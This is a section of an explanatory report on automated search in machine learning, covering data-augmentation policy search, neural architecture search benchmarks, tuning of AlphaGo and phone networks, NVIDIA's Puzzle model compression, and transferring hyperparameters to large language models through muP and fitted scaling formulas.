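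The search for CIFAR-10 took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $7,500 at the price assumed in *Population Based Augmentation* (2019). That paper's method, which is based on population-based training, found an equally good policy in five GPU-hours for about $7.50.

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) then removed almost all of the search in *RandAugment*. For each photograph, it picks N distortions at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at strength M. Only N and M need tuning, which reduces the space from about 10³² policies to about 100. A small grid search is enough, and on CIFAR-10 the researchers tried five combinations.

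| Task | Standard distortions | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet accuracy, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| COCO object detection, ResNet-101 (precision score) | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy with only 4,000 training images | 83.5% | 87.7% | 86.8% |

RandAugment matched AutoAugment on the smaller ImageNet network and beat it on the larger one. AutoAugment was better when there was very little training data. It was also slightly better at object detection, where it used extra distortions designed for the task and a search that took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

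Cubuk and colleagues attribute the result for the large network to AutoAugment's search, which saved computation by using a small network and part of the data as a proxy. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that the best augmentation strength rises with both network size and the amount of data, so a policy chosen on a small task is too weak for a large one. RandAugment has so few settings that a developer can tune it on the real task.

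This tuning can take a lot of compute. *FreeAugment* (2024) puts it at 33 GPU-hours on the small CIFAR images, but *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) reports that the grid can require up to 80 full training runs. The TrivialAugment method needs no tuning because it applies one random distortion at a random strength to each image. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with the published 77.6% for both AutoAugment and RandAugment. That result depended on a wider range of strengths chosen by people, so the method still involved human design.

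### Do the defences of search hold up?

Lindauer and Hutter turned these criticisms into 14 recommendations for NAS research. They define a benchmark as a dataset together with a search space and training code, because otherwise two published CIFAR-10 accuracies say little about the search methods behind them. They also want researchers to report the full cost. If a method runs k searches, briefly trains each winner and then fully trains the best one, the cost is

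k × (T_search + T_valid) + T_final.

The time people spend tuning the search method should count too. If every new dataset requires such tuning, the developer has only swapped one kind of manual work for another. Some researchers now follow this advice. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025), for example, includes a completed checklist confirming that the experiments were run repeatedly and included a comparison with random search.

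Supporters of NAS reply, largely correctly, that the benchmarks in these comparisons were too narrow to show what search can do. Lindauer and Hutter noted that random search often comes within 0.5% of the best possible result on the popular benchmarks, which leaves other methods almost no room to do better. *confopt* (Jha, Moradian et al., 2025) reports that researchers were still testing new gradient-based methods mainly on the DARTS search space, and that the improvements they reported were often within the noise.

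Jha and colleagues built nine variants of that search space by combining three network shapes with three lists of operations. They trained every selected architecture under nine training settings, so that none could win merely because it suited one of them. The ranking of seven search methods differed substantially between variants. A single benchmark can therefore fail to reveal real differences between methods, and a lead on one benchmark is poor evidence that a method is better in general.

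Another reply is that search does better on later, harder benchmarks. When Touayouch and colleagues tested ZAPS on NAS-Bench-101, the gap between the methods widened as the number of tests grew. After 500 tests, ZAPS had found 63 of the 100 best architectures, TPE 37, regularized evolution 20 and random search 5. However, the experiment covered only 9,781 architectures, so the best 100 were the top 1%. Since 500 random draws have about a 99% chance of including at least one of these, a developer who needs only one very good network would gain little from guided search. With 100 tests, random search has about a one-in-three chance of missing the top 1%, while ZAPS found 13 of the best 100. The advantage of guided search is therefore clearest when each trial takes a lot of computation and the developer can run only a few.

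Results are more mixed on tasks that don't involve ordinary photographs. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* collects published results on the ten tasks of NAS-Bench-360, which include classifying sounds, heart signals and satellite data. A variant of DARTS beat a standard image network on seven of the ten tasks, but networks designed by experts on each task also beat the DARTS variant on seven. On such tasks, search seems most useful to people who would otherwise use a standard network unchanged.

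On Unseen NAS, a set of tasks built so that participants could not guess the subject, the best of six NAS methods beat a standard ResNet-18 on each of the seven tasks compared. Taking the best method for each task gave an average error of 15.0%, compared with 26.2% for ResNet-18, but this selection somewhat overstates NAS's advantage. Two of the six methods were random searches, so the result supports automated search in general more than any more sophisticated strategy. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, random search and regularized evolution each won three of six tasks within search spaces written by a language model.

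Search may also be more valuable when the network has to be small or fast as well as accurate, as the results of the phone-sized NASNet-A suggested. *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with 1.04 million weights that recognises emotions from images of eyes. Its guided search beat the best of 100 random candidates, which beat 10 random samples. However, 100 candidates is a fairly small number for random search, and the test covers only one application.

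The comparison by Bello and colleagues shows how much a search's result depends on its exact target. EfficientNet-B6 and a ResNet-RS model both reach 84.0% accuracy, but the ResNet has 164 million weights to EfficientNet's 43 million and needs 1.8 times as many calculations. The ResNet still trained 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPU chips and used less than half the memory. EfficientNet's layers do little arithmetic for each number they read from memory, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The search that produced the smallest EfficientNet worked within a fixed budget of calculations, and the family's advantage is that it needs few of them.

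## Which AI systems were built with automated search?

Companies have used automated search to tune a Go program, design image classifiers for phones and make language models faster. Nearly all the evidence about these systems comes from the people who built them. They usually compared the new system with its predecessor, and only a few also compared it with the results of random choice.

### AlphaGo

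In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Chen and colleagues had tuned it many times during its development. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations of the game and judging the resulting positions in two ways. A neural network called the value network estimated the chance of winning, and a roll-out finished the game with quickly chosen moves to see who won. The team mostly tuned the settings that govern play, such as how broadly to explore and how to weigh the two judgements, because they already had good methods for tuning the networks' training.

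AlphaGo's developers first tried using grid search to tune its settings one at a time. For each value, AlphaGo played 1,000 games against a fixed version of itself, which took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. Testing six settings with five values each would have taken 8.3 days and ignored interactions between the settings. Testing all 15,625 combinations would have taken about 12 years.

With Bayesian optimisation, the team needed only 50 games per test, or about 20 minutes at the same rate, but the results were much noisier. If the true win rate is p, the standard error after N games is √(p(1 − p)/N). For evenly matched players, this is 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 games and 7.1 points after 50, so one short test can't reliably distinguish a 50% player from a 57% player. The optimiser still worked because its model combined results from many similar configurations. It finally recommended the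 configuration with the highest predicted win rate, which guards against choosing one that had merely been lucky.

In two design rounds before the match, tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. The gains accumulated, because each new version started from the settings found for the last. Tuning helped even more with the fast players, which generated training games for the networks and spent only about a quarter of a second on each move. Four versions of these players gained 129 to 300 points on the Elo scale, where a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of games.

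The best values were often far from those people had chosen by hand. Many settings also depended on one another, so changing one or two at a time could not always reach the best combination.

One such dependence led the team to rewrite a formula. Early versions of AlphaGo kept the balance between roll-outs and the value network constant throughout the game. The team wanted it to change with the move number m, so they set the mixing ratio to

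r = σ(σ⁻¹(r₀) + am),

where r₀ is the ratio at the start, a sets how fast it changes, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (They also included a term for how often the search had visited a position, but its best coefficient turned out to be zero.) Attempts to tune this formula by hand had failed, because the best r₀ depended strongly on a. When the team plotted the optimiser's results, they noticed that the good combinations all gave a ratio of about 0.48 at move 150. They therefore replaced r₀ with the ratio at move 150, and am with a(m − 150). They could then change the slope without disturbing the ratio at the point where it mattered most.

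As AlphaGo improved, the optimiser also gave increasing weight to the value network, so the team eventually dropped roll-outs from later versions, including AlphaGo Zero. In both cases the optimiser only adjusted numbers, and people decided what the pattern in those numbers meant for the design.

The team also tuned a formula that divided the two hours of playing time among the moves. With the tuned formula, which allotted the most time around move 150, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that used 30 seconds for every move. The paper's abstract attributes the 66.5% to tuning the AlphaGo agent in general, but its detailed results attribute it to the time formula.

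All these win rates come from games between versions of AlphaGo, so they don't show how much tuning helped against Lee Sedol. Chen and colleagues also did not run random search with the same number of games for comparison. They have better evidence that the optimiser beat hand-tuning, since the team had tuned many of the same settings by hand.

### A tuning service for Google

Google offered its staff this kind of tuning through Vizier, the service that Melis and colleagues later used for their language models. In *Google Vizier*, Moitra and Sculley (2017) call it the company's "de facto parameter tuning engine". A team supplies only the range of each setting and a score for each trial, so Vizier can tune a learning rate, the colours of a web page or the shape of a simulated wing.

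Vizier can also use results from earlier tuning jobs in new ones, and Google sold access to its main functions through a cloud product called HyperTune. Vizier's use within Google is good evidence that automated tuning had become routine there by 2017, but usage alone doesn't show how much Google's models gained from it.

### Image classifiers for phones

A network for a phone has to be fast as well as accurate. Many earlier searches estimated speed by counting calculations, which can be misleading. *MnasNet* (2018), from Google, compares two networks that need almost the same number of calculations, 575 million and 564 million. On a Pixel phone, the first took 113 milliseconds per image and the second took 183.

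The MnasNet search therefore ran every candidate on a real phone. It maximised

accuracy × (delay / T)^w,

where T is the target delay, here 75 milliseconds, and w = −0.07. The researchers had observed that doubling a network's delay usually raises its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. They wanted two such networks to get the same score, which requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1, or w ≈ −0.07. A slightly slow network therefore loses a little of its score and stays in the running.

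Applied to the final accuracies on ImageNet, the formula gives:

| Network | Design | Accuracy | Delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Human | 72.0% | 75 ms | 0.720 |
| MobileNetV2, wider version | Human | 74.7% | 143 ms | 0.714 |
| NASNet-A, phone version | Search | 74.0% | 183 ms | 0.695 |
| MnasNet-A1 | Search | 75.2% | 78 ms | 0.750 |
| MnasNet-A3 | Search | 76.7% | 103 ms | 0.750 |

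MnasNet-A1 and MnasNet-A3 came from the same search and have the same score, so a developer can choose between them based on how much delay she can accept.

Researchers had built the search space around MobileNetV2. The search could make each part of the network one layer deeper or shallower and 25% wider or narrower, and choose the type and size of the convolutions. Unlike in NASNet, different parts of the network could have different layers. The controller sampled about 8,000 networks, each trained on ImageNet for five epochs. This took 4.5 days on 64 TPU chips. The researchers then trained the best 15 networks in full.

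MnasNet-A1 was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than MobileNetV2 at nearly the same speed. Part of this gain came from squeeze-and-excitation, a recent human invention that strengthens or weakens whole channels of the image. A search without it still found a model with 74.5% accuracy at 77 milliseconds, which kept most of the improvement.

*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), from an overlapping group at Google, describes a mixture of search and manual work. The larger of its two networks started from MnasNet-A1. For the smaller one, the researchers ran a new search with w = −0.15, because accuracy changes more steeply with delay in small networks. A second program, NetAdapt, then trimmed both networks layer by layer. At each step, it generated several cuts that would each save at least 1% of the original delay, briefly trained the resulting networks, and kept the cut with the best trade-off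 between accuracy and delay.

The researchers then changed parts that the search could not reach. They rearranged the last few layers, which saved 7 milliseconds, and halved the number of filters in the first layer, which saved another 2. They also replaced a standard function in the deeper half of the network with h-swish, a cheaper form of a function called swish:

swish(x) = x · σ(x), h-swish(x) = x · min(max(x + 3, 0), 6) / 6.

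This raised the accuracy of the larger network from 74.5% to 75.2% and added about a millisecond. Keeping the delay that small took more manual work, since a straightforward version of h-swish would have made the network 6 milliseconds slower.

The finished network matched MnasNet-A1's accuracy and ran in 51 milliseconds instead of 71 on the same phone. People made the changes to the first and last layers, and those two changes alone account for 9 of the 20 milliseconds saved. The paper calls the best way to combine search with human intuition an open question.

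*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) used search for an even smaller part of the final result, finding only the smallest network in the family, EfficientNet-B0. Tan and Le used MnasNet's search space and almost the same objective, but they replaced measured latency with the number of calculations because they were not targeting a particular device. Bello and colleagues later found that this choice made EfficientNet slow to train on TPU chips.

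The seven larger networks, B1 to B7, came from a scaling rule that people devised. At scaling level φ, the rule multiplies depth by α^φ, width by β^φ and image size by γ^φ. Doubling the depth doubles the number of calculations, while doubling the width or the image size roughly quadruples it. Tan and Le therefore required αβ²γ² ≈ 2, so that each increase of one level would roughly double the computation. A small grid search on B0 gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15.

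EfficientNet-B0 classified 77.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. B7 reached 84.3%, matching the best previous network with less than an eighth of its weights. The whole increase came from scaling, and the same scaling rule also improved MobileNet and ResNet, which people had designed. But Tan and Le stress that the result of scaling depends heavily on the starting network, so the search for B0 probably improved every model in the family.

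### How Puzzle speeds up a trained language model

Training thousands of large language models to compare them is infeasible, so *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) starts from an already trained model. The method, developed at the chip company NVIDIA, searches for more efficient replacements for the model's individual layers.

Each layer of such a model has two main parts. The attention part lets each token, a word or piece of a word, draw on information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. While generating text, the model stores data about all earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache. For long texts, this cache can take up more room than the weights.

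Puzzle proceeds in five steps:

1. People list alternatives for every layer. For Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers, they allowed six versions of the attention part and nine of the feed-forward part, including smaller versions and leaving the part out. This gives 54 options per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.
2. The program trains each alternative to imitate the part it would replace. It trains the attention and feed-forward versions separately, so it needs at most 15 pieces per layer instead of 54.
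3. It measures the time and memory that each alternative needs on the target chip. It also puts each one into the original model on its own and measures how much the model's predictions change.
4. It chooses one option per layer so that the total change is as small as possible within the limits on speed and memory.
5. It retrains the assembled model to imitate the original, because the new parts have not yet worked together.

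The fourth step uses mixed-integer programming, a standard method for problems with yes-or-no choices. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the program picks option j for layer i, and 0 otherwise. Let sᵢⱼ be the damage that this option does to the predictions, tᵢⱼ its running time and mᵢⱼ its memory. The program then minimises

Σ sᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, with Σ tᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ T and Σ mᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ M,

where the sums run over all layers and options, and exactly one xᵢⱼ in each layer equals 1.

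Take a model with two layers, three options for each, and limits of 10 milliseconds and 6 gigabytes:

| Option | Damage | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, original | 0 | 8 ms | 4 GB |
| Layer 1, reduced | 0.06 | 5 ms | 3 GB |
| Layer 1, removed | 0.30 | 0 ms | 0 GB |
| Layer 2, original | 0 | 8 ms | 4 GB |
| Layer 2, reduced | 0.03 | 2 ms | 3 GB |
| Layer 2, removed | 0.05 | 0 ms | 0 GB |

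There are nine combinations. Keeping both original layers would take 16 milliseconds, which is too slow. Keeping layer 1 and reducing layer 2 does 0.03 of damage and takes exactly 10 milliseconds, but it needs 7 gigabytes, which is too much memory. Reducing both layers meets both limits, with a total damage of 0.09. The best choice is to keep layer 1 and remove layer 2, which does 0.05 of damage and needs 8 milliseconds and 4 gigabytes. With 80 layers nobody could check every combination, but standard software finds a good one within seconds.

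Adding up the damage is only an approximation, because Puzzle measures the damage from reducing layer 2 while layer 1 is still intact. If the program reduces both, layer 2 receives slightly different inputs, and the true damage may be more or less than 0.09.

### What Puzzle achieved

Puzzle produced Nemotron-51B from Llama-3.1-70B. The new model keeps 98.4% of the original's average benchmark accuracy and generates 1.76 to 2.17 times as much text per second on each chip, depending on the lengths of the input and output. The final retraining used 45 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for the original model. The design is irregular because Puzzle left layers 16 to 42 almost unchanged and cut heavily before and after them. NVIDIA had to adapt its own software to run such a model efficiently, because the software was written for models whose attention layers all had the same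 shape.

Bercovich and Ronen's group did test random choice, by assembling a model from randomly chosen pieces under the same speed limit. After they retrained this model and Nemotron-51B on 10 billion tokens, the random model kept 86.6% of the original model's accuracy, compared with 98.6% for Nemotron-51B. They also compared the optimiser with a simpler rule that sets one layer at a time. Before the final retraining, the model built with the optimiser scored 78.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the one built with the simpler rule scored 70.7%.

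This gap is much larger than those Yang and colleagues found in image search spaces, where almost any random architecture performed well. Puzzle's search space includes many harmful options, such as removing an important layer, so choosing well matters more. However, the comparison was only with random sampling, and random search would have been a stronger baseline.

NVIDIA has since applied the method to newer models. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to gpt-oss Acceleration*. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them.

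| | gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of original, in weights | about 120 billion | 121 billion |
| Size after search | 88 billion | 75 billion |
| Output per second on an eight-chip server | 1.22× (short texts), 1.63× (long texts) | about 2× |
| Average accuracy, original | 58.2% | 71.9% |
| Average accuracy after search | 58.7% | 70.7% |

The search removed a quarter of the gpt-oss model's experts and limited 8 of its 18 full-attention layers to the latest 8,192 tokens. On a single chip, where memory is tighter, the new model produced 2.82 times as much long text per second as the original.

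The slightly higher accuracy of gpt-oss-puzzle-88B does not show that the search improved the model. After the search, the team trained the new model further with reinforcement learning, and they changed how it represents the positions of tokens in long texts. The new model scored 56.0% on RULER, a test of long texts, compared with 45.8% for the original, but the team acknowledges that the original might also benefit from the new position setting. Without RULER, the new model would average 59.0% over the other seven tests and the original 60.0%. On AA-LCR, another long-text test, the new model scored 40.8%, compared with 46.8% for the original, even though the team had used this test to decide which attention layers to shorten.

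The speed figures also need to be adjusted for the new model's longer answers. Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort. At medium effort, the new model wrote 57% more tokens per answer than the original, which offsets nearly all of the 63% speed gain on long texts. At high effort, its answers were only 9% longer.

The Nemotron 3 project addressed the problem of adding up damage scores by cutting the model in three rounds, briefly retraining it and measuring the damage again after each one. The resulting model averaged 69.05% on ten benchmarks, compared with 68.48% for a single round, so adding up the scores seems to have done little harm. The final model can handle eight requests of a million tokens each at once on a single H100 chip, while the original could handle only one. It lost more accuracy on some tasks than the average suggests, falling from 59.5% to 56.9% on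 SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems.

### Language models for phones and laptops

The company Liquid AI used search to choose the architecture of new language models before training them. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a search that ran each candidate on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor. The search rejected candidates that were too slow or used too much memory, then trained the rest on a reference dataset and compared them on more than 50 language tasks.

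The search could combine attention with many recent alternatives, including state-space layers, which summarise the text so far in a memory of fixed size, but it repeatedly produced a simpler design. Most layers in that design use a short convolution, which mixes each token with its close neighbours, and a few use attention to retrieve information from further back. The 1.2-billion-weight model has 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers. Adding state-space layers did not improve quality within the same limits and usually made the model slower.

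On a newer Samsung phone, this model generated 70 tokens per second after a 1,000-token prompt, compared with 68 for Google's Gemma-3-1B and 55 for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. With a 4,000-token prompt, Gemma was faster, at 67 tokens per second compared with 56 for this model.

Liquid AI had tried an evolutionary search the year before, using proxies for quality and speed that did not reliably predict results on real tasks and devices. According to the LFM2 team, replacing the proxies with direct measurements mattered much more than the choice of search strategy or the details of the search space. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the team used internal tasks and does not report the number of candidates or their scores.

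Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *LLMForge*, searching for small language models for four kinds of chip, one real and three simulated. The best architectures differed visibly between chips. On two of the simulated chips, reading the KV cache took most of the time, so the search favoured architectures with a smaller cache and wider feed-forward layers. A developer who copies a design made for another chip may therefore lose speed.

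Jiang's group also replaced their evolutionary search with random search. They compared the two by hypervolume, which is larger when a search finds better trade-offs between model size and prediction error. Evolutionary search reached 1.05 and random search 0.97, only about 8% lower.

### How common is automated search?

A list of successful systems doesn't show how often developers use search. Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. Most who had run experiments had tuned their hyperparameters, but mainly by hand or with a simple grid. Few had used Bayesian optimisation or similar methods. A year later, Bischl and colleagues similarly complained that practitioners used the more sophisticated methods too little.

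The survey covers researchers who publish papers, and practice inside companies may be quite different. Google had a shared tuning service by 2017, while an academic group may have to set up its own software for a single project. The survey also predates the use of search on large language models. NVIDIA's repeated use of Puzzle shows that at least one large company now relies on architecture search for models it releases, but a few releases don't show how common this is. Companies have little reason to publish searches that failed, so the published cases probably make search look more useful than it usually is.

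## How are settings chosen for models too large to train many times?

Training a large language model can take months on thousands of chips. If one run takes three months, a random search with 60 trials would take 15 years if run one at a time, or 60 times as many chips if run all at once. Stopping bad runs early helps, but every trial still has to start with the full-size model. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of theory about language models, calls ordinary hyperparameter search infeasible at this scale.

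Developers search for good settings on a small model and use them on the large one, but the best settings change with size. *Tensor Programs V* (Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, 2022) trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 and varied their width, the number of units in each hidden layer, from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest one, or made its training break down.

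### Maximal update parametrisation

Greg Yang's group explain the shift with a tiny network that has one input x, n hidden units and one output. Hidden unit i multiplies x by an input weight uᵢ, and the output adds up the hidden units using output weights vᵢ:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x.

Standard scaling draws each uᵢ at random with variance 1 and each vᵢ with variance 1/n. The products are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, and the output starts at about the same size whatever the width.

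Training upsets this balance. The gradient for vᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, and the gradient for uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ. With a learning rate of 1, the first step therefore adds θuᵢ to vᵢ and θvᵢ to uᵢ, where θ depends on the error. If θ is small, the output changes by about

θ(Σuᵢ² + Σvᵢ²)x.

Squares are never negative, so these terms can't cancel. The first sum is roughly n and the second roughly 1. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore doubles the effect of changing the output weights, from 1,000θx to 2,000θx, so a step that was the right size before is now too large.

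Halving the learning rate everywhere would bring this effect back to 1,000θx. But it would also halve the effect of changing the input weights, from θx to 0.5θx, so the input weights of a very wide network would hardly change during training.

Maximal update parametrisation (μP) avoids this by correcting each layer separately. In the example, it halves the learning rate of the output weights and doubles that of the input weights. It also draws the output weights with a quarter of the variance used at width 1,000, where standard scaling would halve it. The output weights now contribute ½ × 2,000θx = 1,000θx. The sum Σvᵢ² falls to 0.5, so the input weights contribute 2 × 0.5θx = θx. Both contributions are the same as at width 1,000.

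In a deeper network, doubling the width has these effects under μP:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, plain gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | doubled | unchanged |
| Hidden | halved | unchanged | halved |
| Output | quartered | halved | halved |

Standard scaling leaves all learning rates unchanged. Adam, the usual training method for language models, needs different corrections because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. In Transformers, μP also divides the similarity score that attention computes for two tokens by d, the number of entries in each vector compared, instead of by √d.

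With these corrections, a given learning rate changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. As the network gets wider, the curve of loss against learning rate settles into a fixed shape, so the best learning rate barely changes. Tuning on a small model is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a small width while the loss keeps improving at larger widths, since otherwise nobody would need the large model. Experiments show that this happens, but the group acknowledges that the theory doesn't explain why.

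The largest test used the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. Greg Yang's group reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights, and ran a random search on this small model. The search took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. With the settings it found, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model that the group retrained with GPT-3's original settings. The model with the new settings did about as well on language tasks as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion weights.

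Some of this gain may have other causes. The group mistakenly used a different method of handling token positions in the retrained model than in the new one. The group also trained the new model at higher numerical precision, because its training kept failing at lower precision.

They report no such problems with BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million weights. Using μP to copy settings from a 13-million-weight model lowered BERT-large's test loss from 1.731 to 1.683, and the search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. When they copied the small model's settings without μP, training failed.

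Searching on a small model also gave more reliable results for the same computation. On a translation task, the same amount of computation allowed either five trials with the full-size model or 64 with one a quarter as wide. The group repeated each search 25 times and scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The median score was 35.33 for the small-model search and 35.00 for the full-size one. The gap was larger at the 25th percentile, where the small-model search scored 35.27 and the full-size one 33.62.

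### Formulas for learning rate and batch size

A developer using μP still has to search on the small model, and μP gives no rule for how the learning rate should change with the amount of training data. Developers can also train many small models, record the best settings for each, and fit a formula to the results.

Houyi Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this with 3,700 language models. The experiments took nearly a million hours of computing on NVIDIA H800 chips and processed about 100 trillion tokens. For each combination of model size and amount of data, the group tested a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. They then fitted two formulas, which they call the Step Law:

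η = 1.79 N^(−0.713) D^(0.307) and B = 0.58 D^(0.571).

Here η is the highest learning rate in the run, B is the batch size in tokens, N is the number of weights outside the word embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, this gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and batches of 1.1 million tokens. Doubling the data raises the learning rate by 24% and the batch size by 49%. Doubling the model size lowers the learning rate by 39% and does not change the batch size.

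The group left this combination of size and data out of the fit and used it as a test. They trained 120 models with different settings, and the formula's settings gave a loss only 0.09% above the best. Settings from four earlier formulas gave losses 0.37% to 0.95% above the best. The formula also came within 0.25% of the best loss on training data that was 57% program code, and within 0.5% on mixture-of-experts models. The nearly flat loss around the optimum helps, because a small error in the learning rate raises the loss only slightly.

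Published formulas differ on whether the learning rate should rise or fall as the training data grows. An earlier formula from Microsoft lowers it in proportion to D^(−0.32), where D is the amount of data, while the Step Law raises it. A likely reason is that the Step Law also increases the batch size, and larger batches usually allow higher learning rates.

The best peak learning rate also depends on the schedule for lowering it. Houyi Li's group lowered the rate to 0.00001 by the end of every run. When they used the more common schedule, which ends at a tenth of the peak rate, the best peak rate was lower. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) therefore warns that comparing the formula with measured optima means little unless the optimiser and schedule are fixed.

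The formula also has no theory behind it, so it could fail far outside the tested range. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the test with a billion weights used.

Fitted formulas can also guide the choice of architecture. In *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained 170 language models on 10 billion tokens each and fitted a formula that predicts loss from depth, width and other dimensions. They combined it with a model that estimates running time on an NVIDIA chip for robots and vehicles, and they say this cuts the time needed to choose an architecture from months to days.

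### Where transfer fails

The theory behind μP covers changes in width, and settings transfer less dependably when anything else changes. In the experiments by Greg Yang's group, most settings carried over to deeper Transformers, but the best spread of the initial weights did not. Transfer across depth also failed in Transformers that normalise the signal after each layer instead of before it.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, doesn't transfer reliably either. Like dropout, it limits memorisation, so the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as model size.

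Studies disagree on whether settings chosen in short training runs also work for longer ones. In small experiments, Greg Yang's group found that they did, provided the short runs had at least about 5,000 steps. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings need adjusting when a model is trained on more tokens. The newer result is probably the better guide for language models, since the earlier experiments used very small Transformers and a small text dataset.

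The same 2025 paper adapts CompleteP, a method for transferring settings across both width and depth, and adds separate rules for changes in batch size. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses μP for the learning rate and multiplies the batch size by the square root of the increase in width, so a network four times as wide gets batches twice as large. Under the Step Law, the batch size would change only if the amount of data did. Researchers have not settled on one rule, and a developer may need to combine several. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* describes μP and the Step Law as complementary, with μP accounting for width and the Step Law for data.

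### Do architectures keep their advantage at larger sizes?

μP adjusts the settings of an architecture that people have already chosen. If the architecture itself comes from a search on small models, its advantage may disappear in larger ones. The Evolved Transformer, whose energy use researchers had disputed, is a good test because other groups later retrained it at several sizes.

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) started an evolutionary search from the ordinary Transformer, in a space of about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ architectures. Training one Transformer fully on the paper's English–German translation task took ten hours on a TPU chip. The researchers looked for a proxy that needed less compute, using part of the data or very short runs, but none predicted the results of full training well enough.

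They therefore varied the length of training. The program first gave every candidate a short run. After a set number of candidates, it calculated the population's average score, and from then on it gave more training to any new candidate that beat this average. Later it added a second, higher threshold in the same way. Unlike successive halving, this method doesn't need a fixed list of candidates at the start, so evolution can keep producing new ones.

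The winning architecture added branching convolution layers near the input. It matched the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights, and its largest version set a record of 29.8 BLEU. At about 7 million weights, small enough for a phone, it beat the Transformer by 0.7 BLEU. *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (So, 2019), a post on Google's research blog, reports that the gains were largest in small models.

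Two years later, Narang, Fedus and colleagues rebuilt the Evolved Transformer and dozens of other variants in one shared codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). With about 220 million weights, the Evolved Transformer scored 26.58 BLEU on English–German translation, the task it had evolved on, compared with 26.62 for the ordinary Transformer. Its final loss in general language training was slightly worse, at 1.863 compared with 1.838. It did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but much worse at summarising news articles.

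Most of the other changes didn't help either. Those that did were mainly small adjustments, such as a different activation function, or changes that made the model larger or slower. Several of them also came from the codebase used for the test.

Narang's group used the same training settings for every variant, which may have put some at a disadvantage. David So and colleagues, for instance, had trained the Evolved Transformer and the ordinary Transformer with different learning-rate schedules, because each did best with its own. Narang's group argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. They also tried to improve one variant, the Universal Transformer, with 25 other configurations. Only two improved on its first result, and none matched the ordinary Transformer.

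Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, then trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. On SuperGLUE, the Evolved Transformer started level and fell behind:

| Size | Weights, ordinary / Evolved | Ordinary Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million / 19 million | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 60 million / 79 million | 65.3 | 66.2 |
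| Base | 223 million / 218 million | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 738 million / 1.0 billion | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9 billion / 2.2 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The largest Evolved Transformer had fewer weights than the model it was compared with, but it used more computation, so its smaller size doesn't fully explain the result. Which of the ten architectures performed best depended on the amount of computation. The ordinary Transformer improved fastest as it grew, although it wasn't the best at every size. A search that compared only tiny models could therefore have rejected it.

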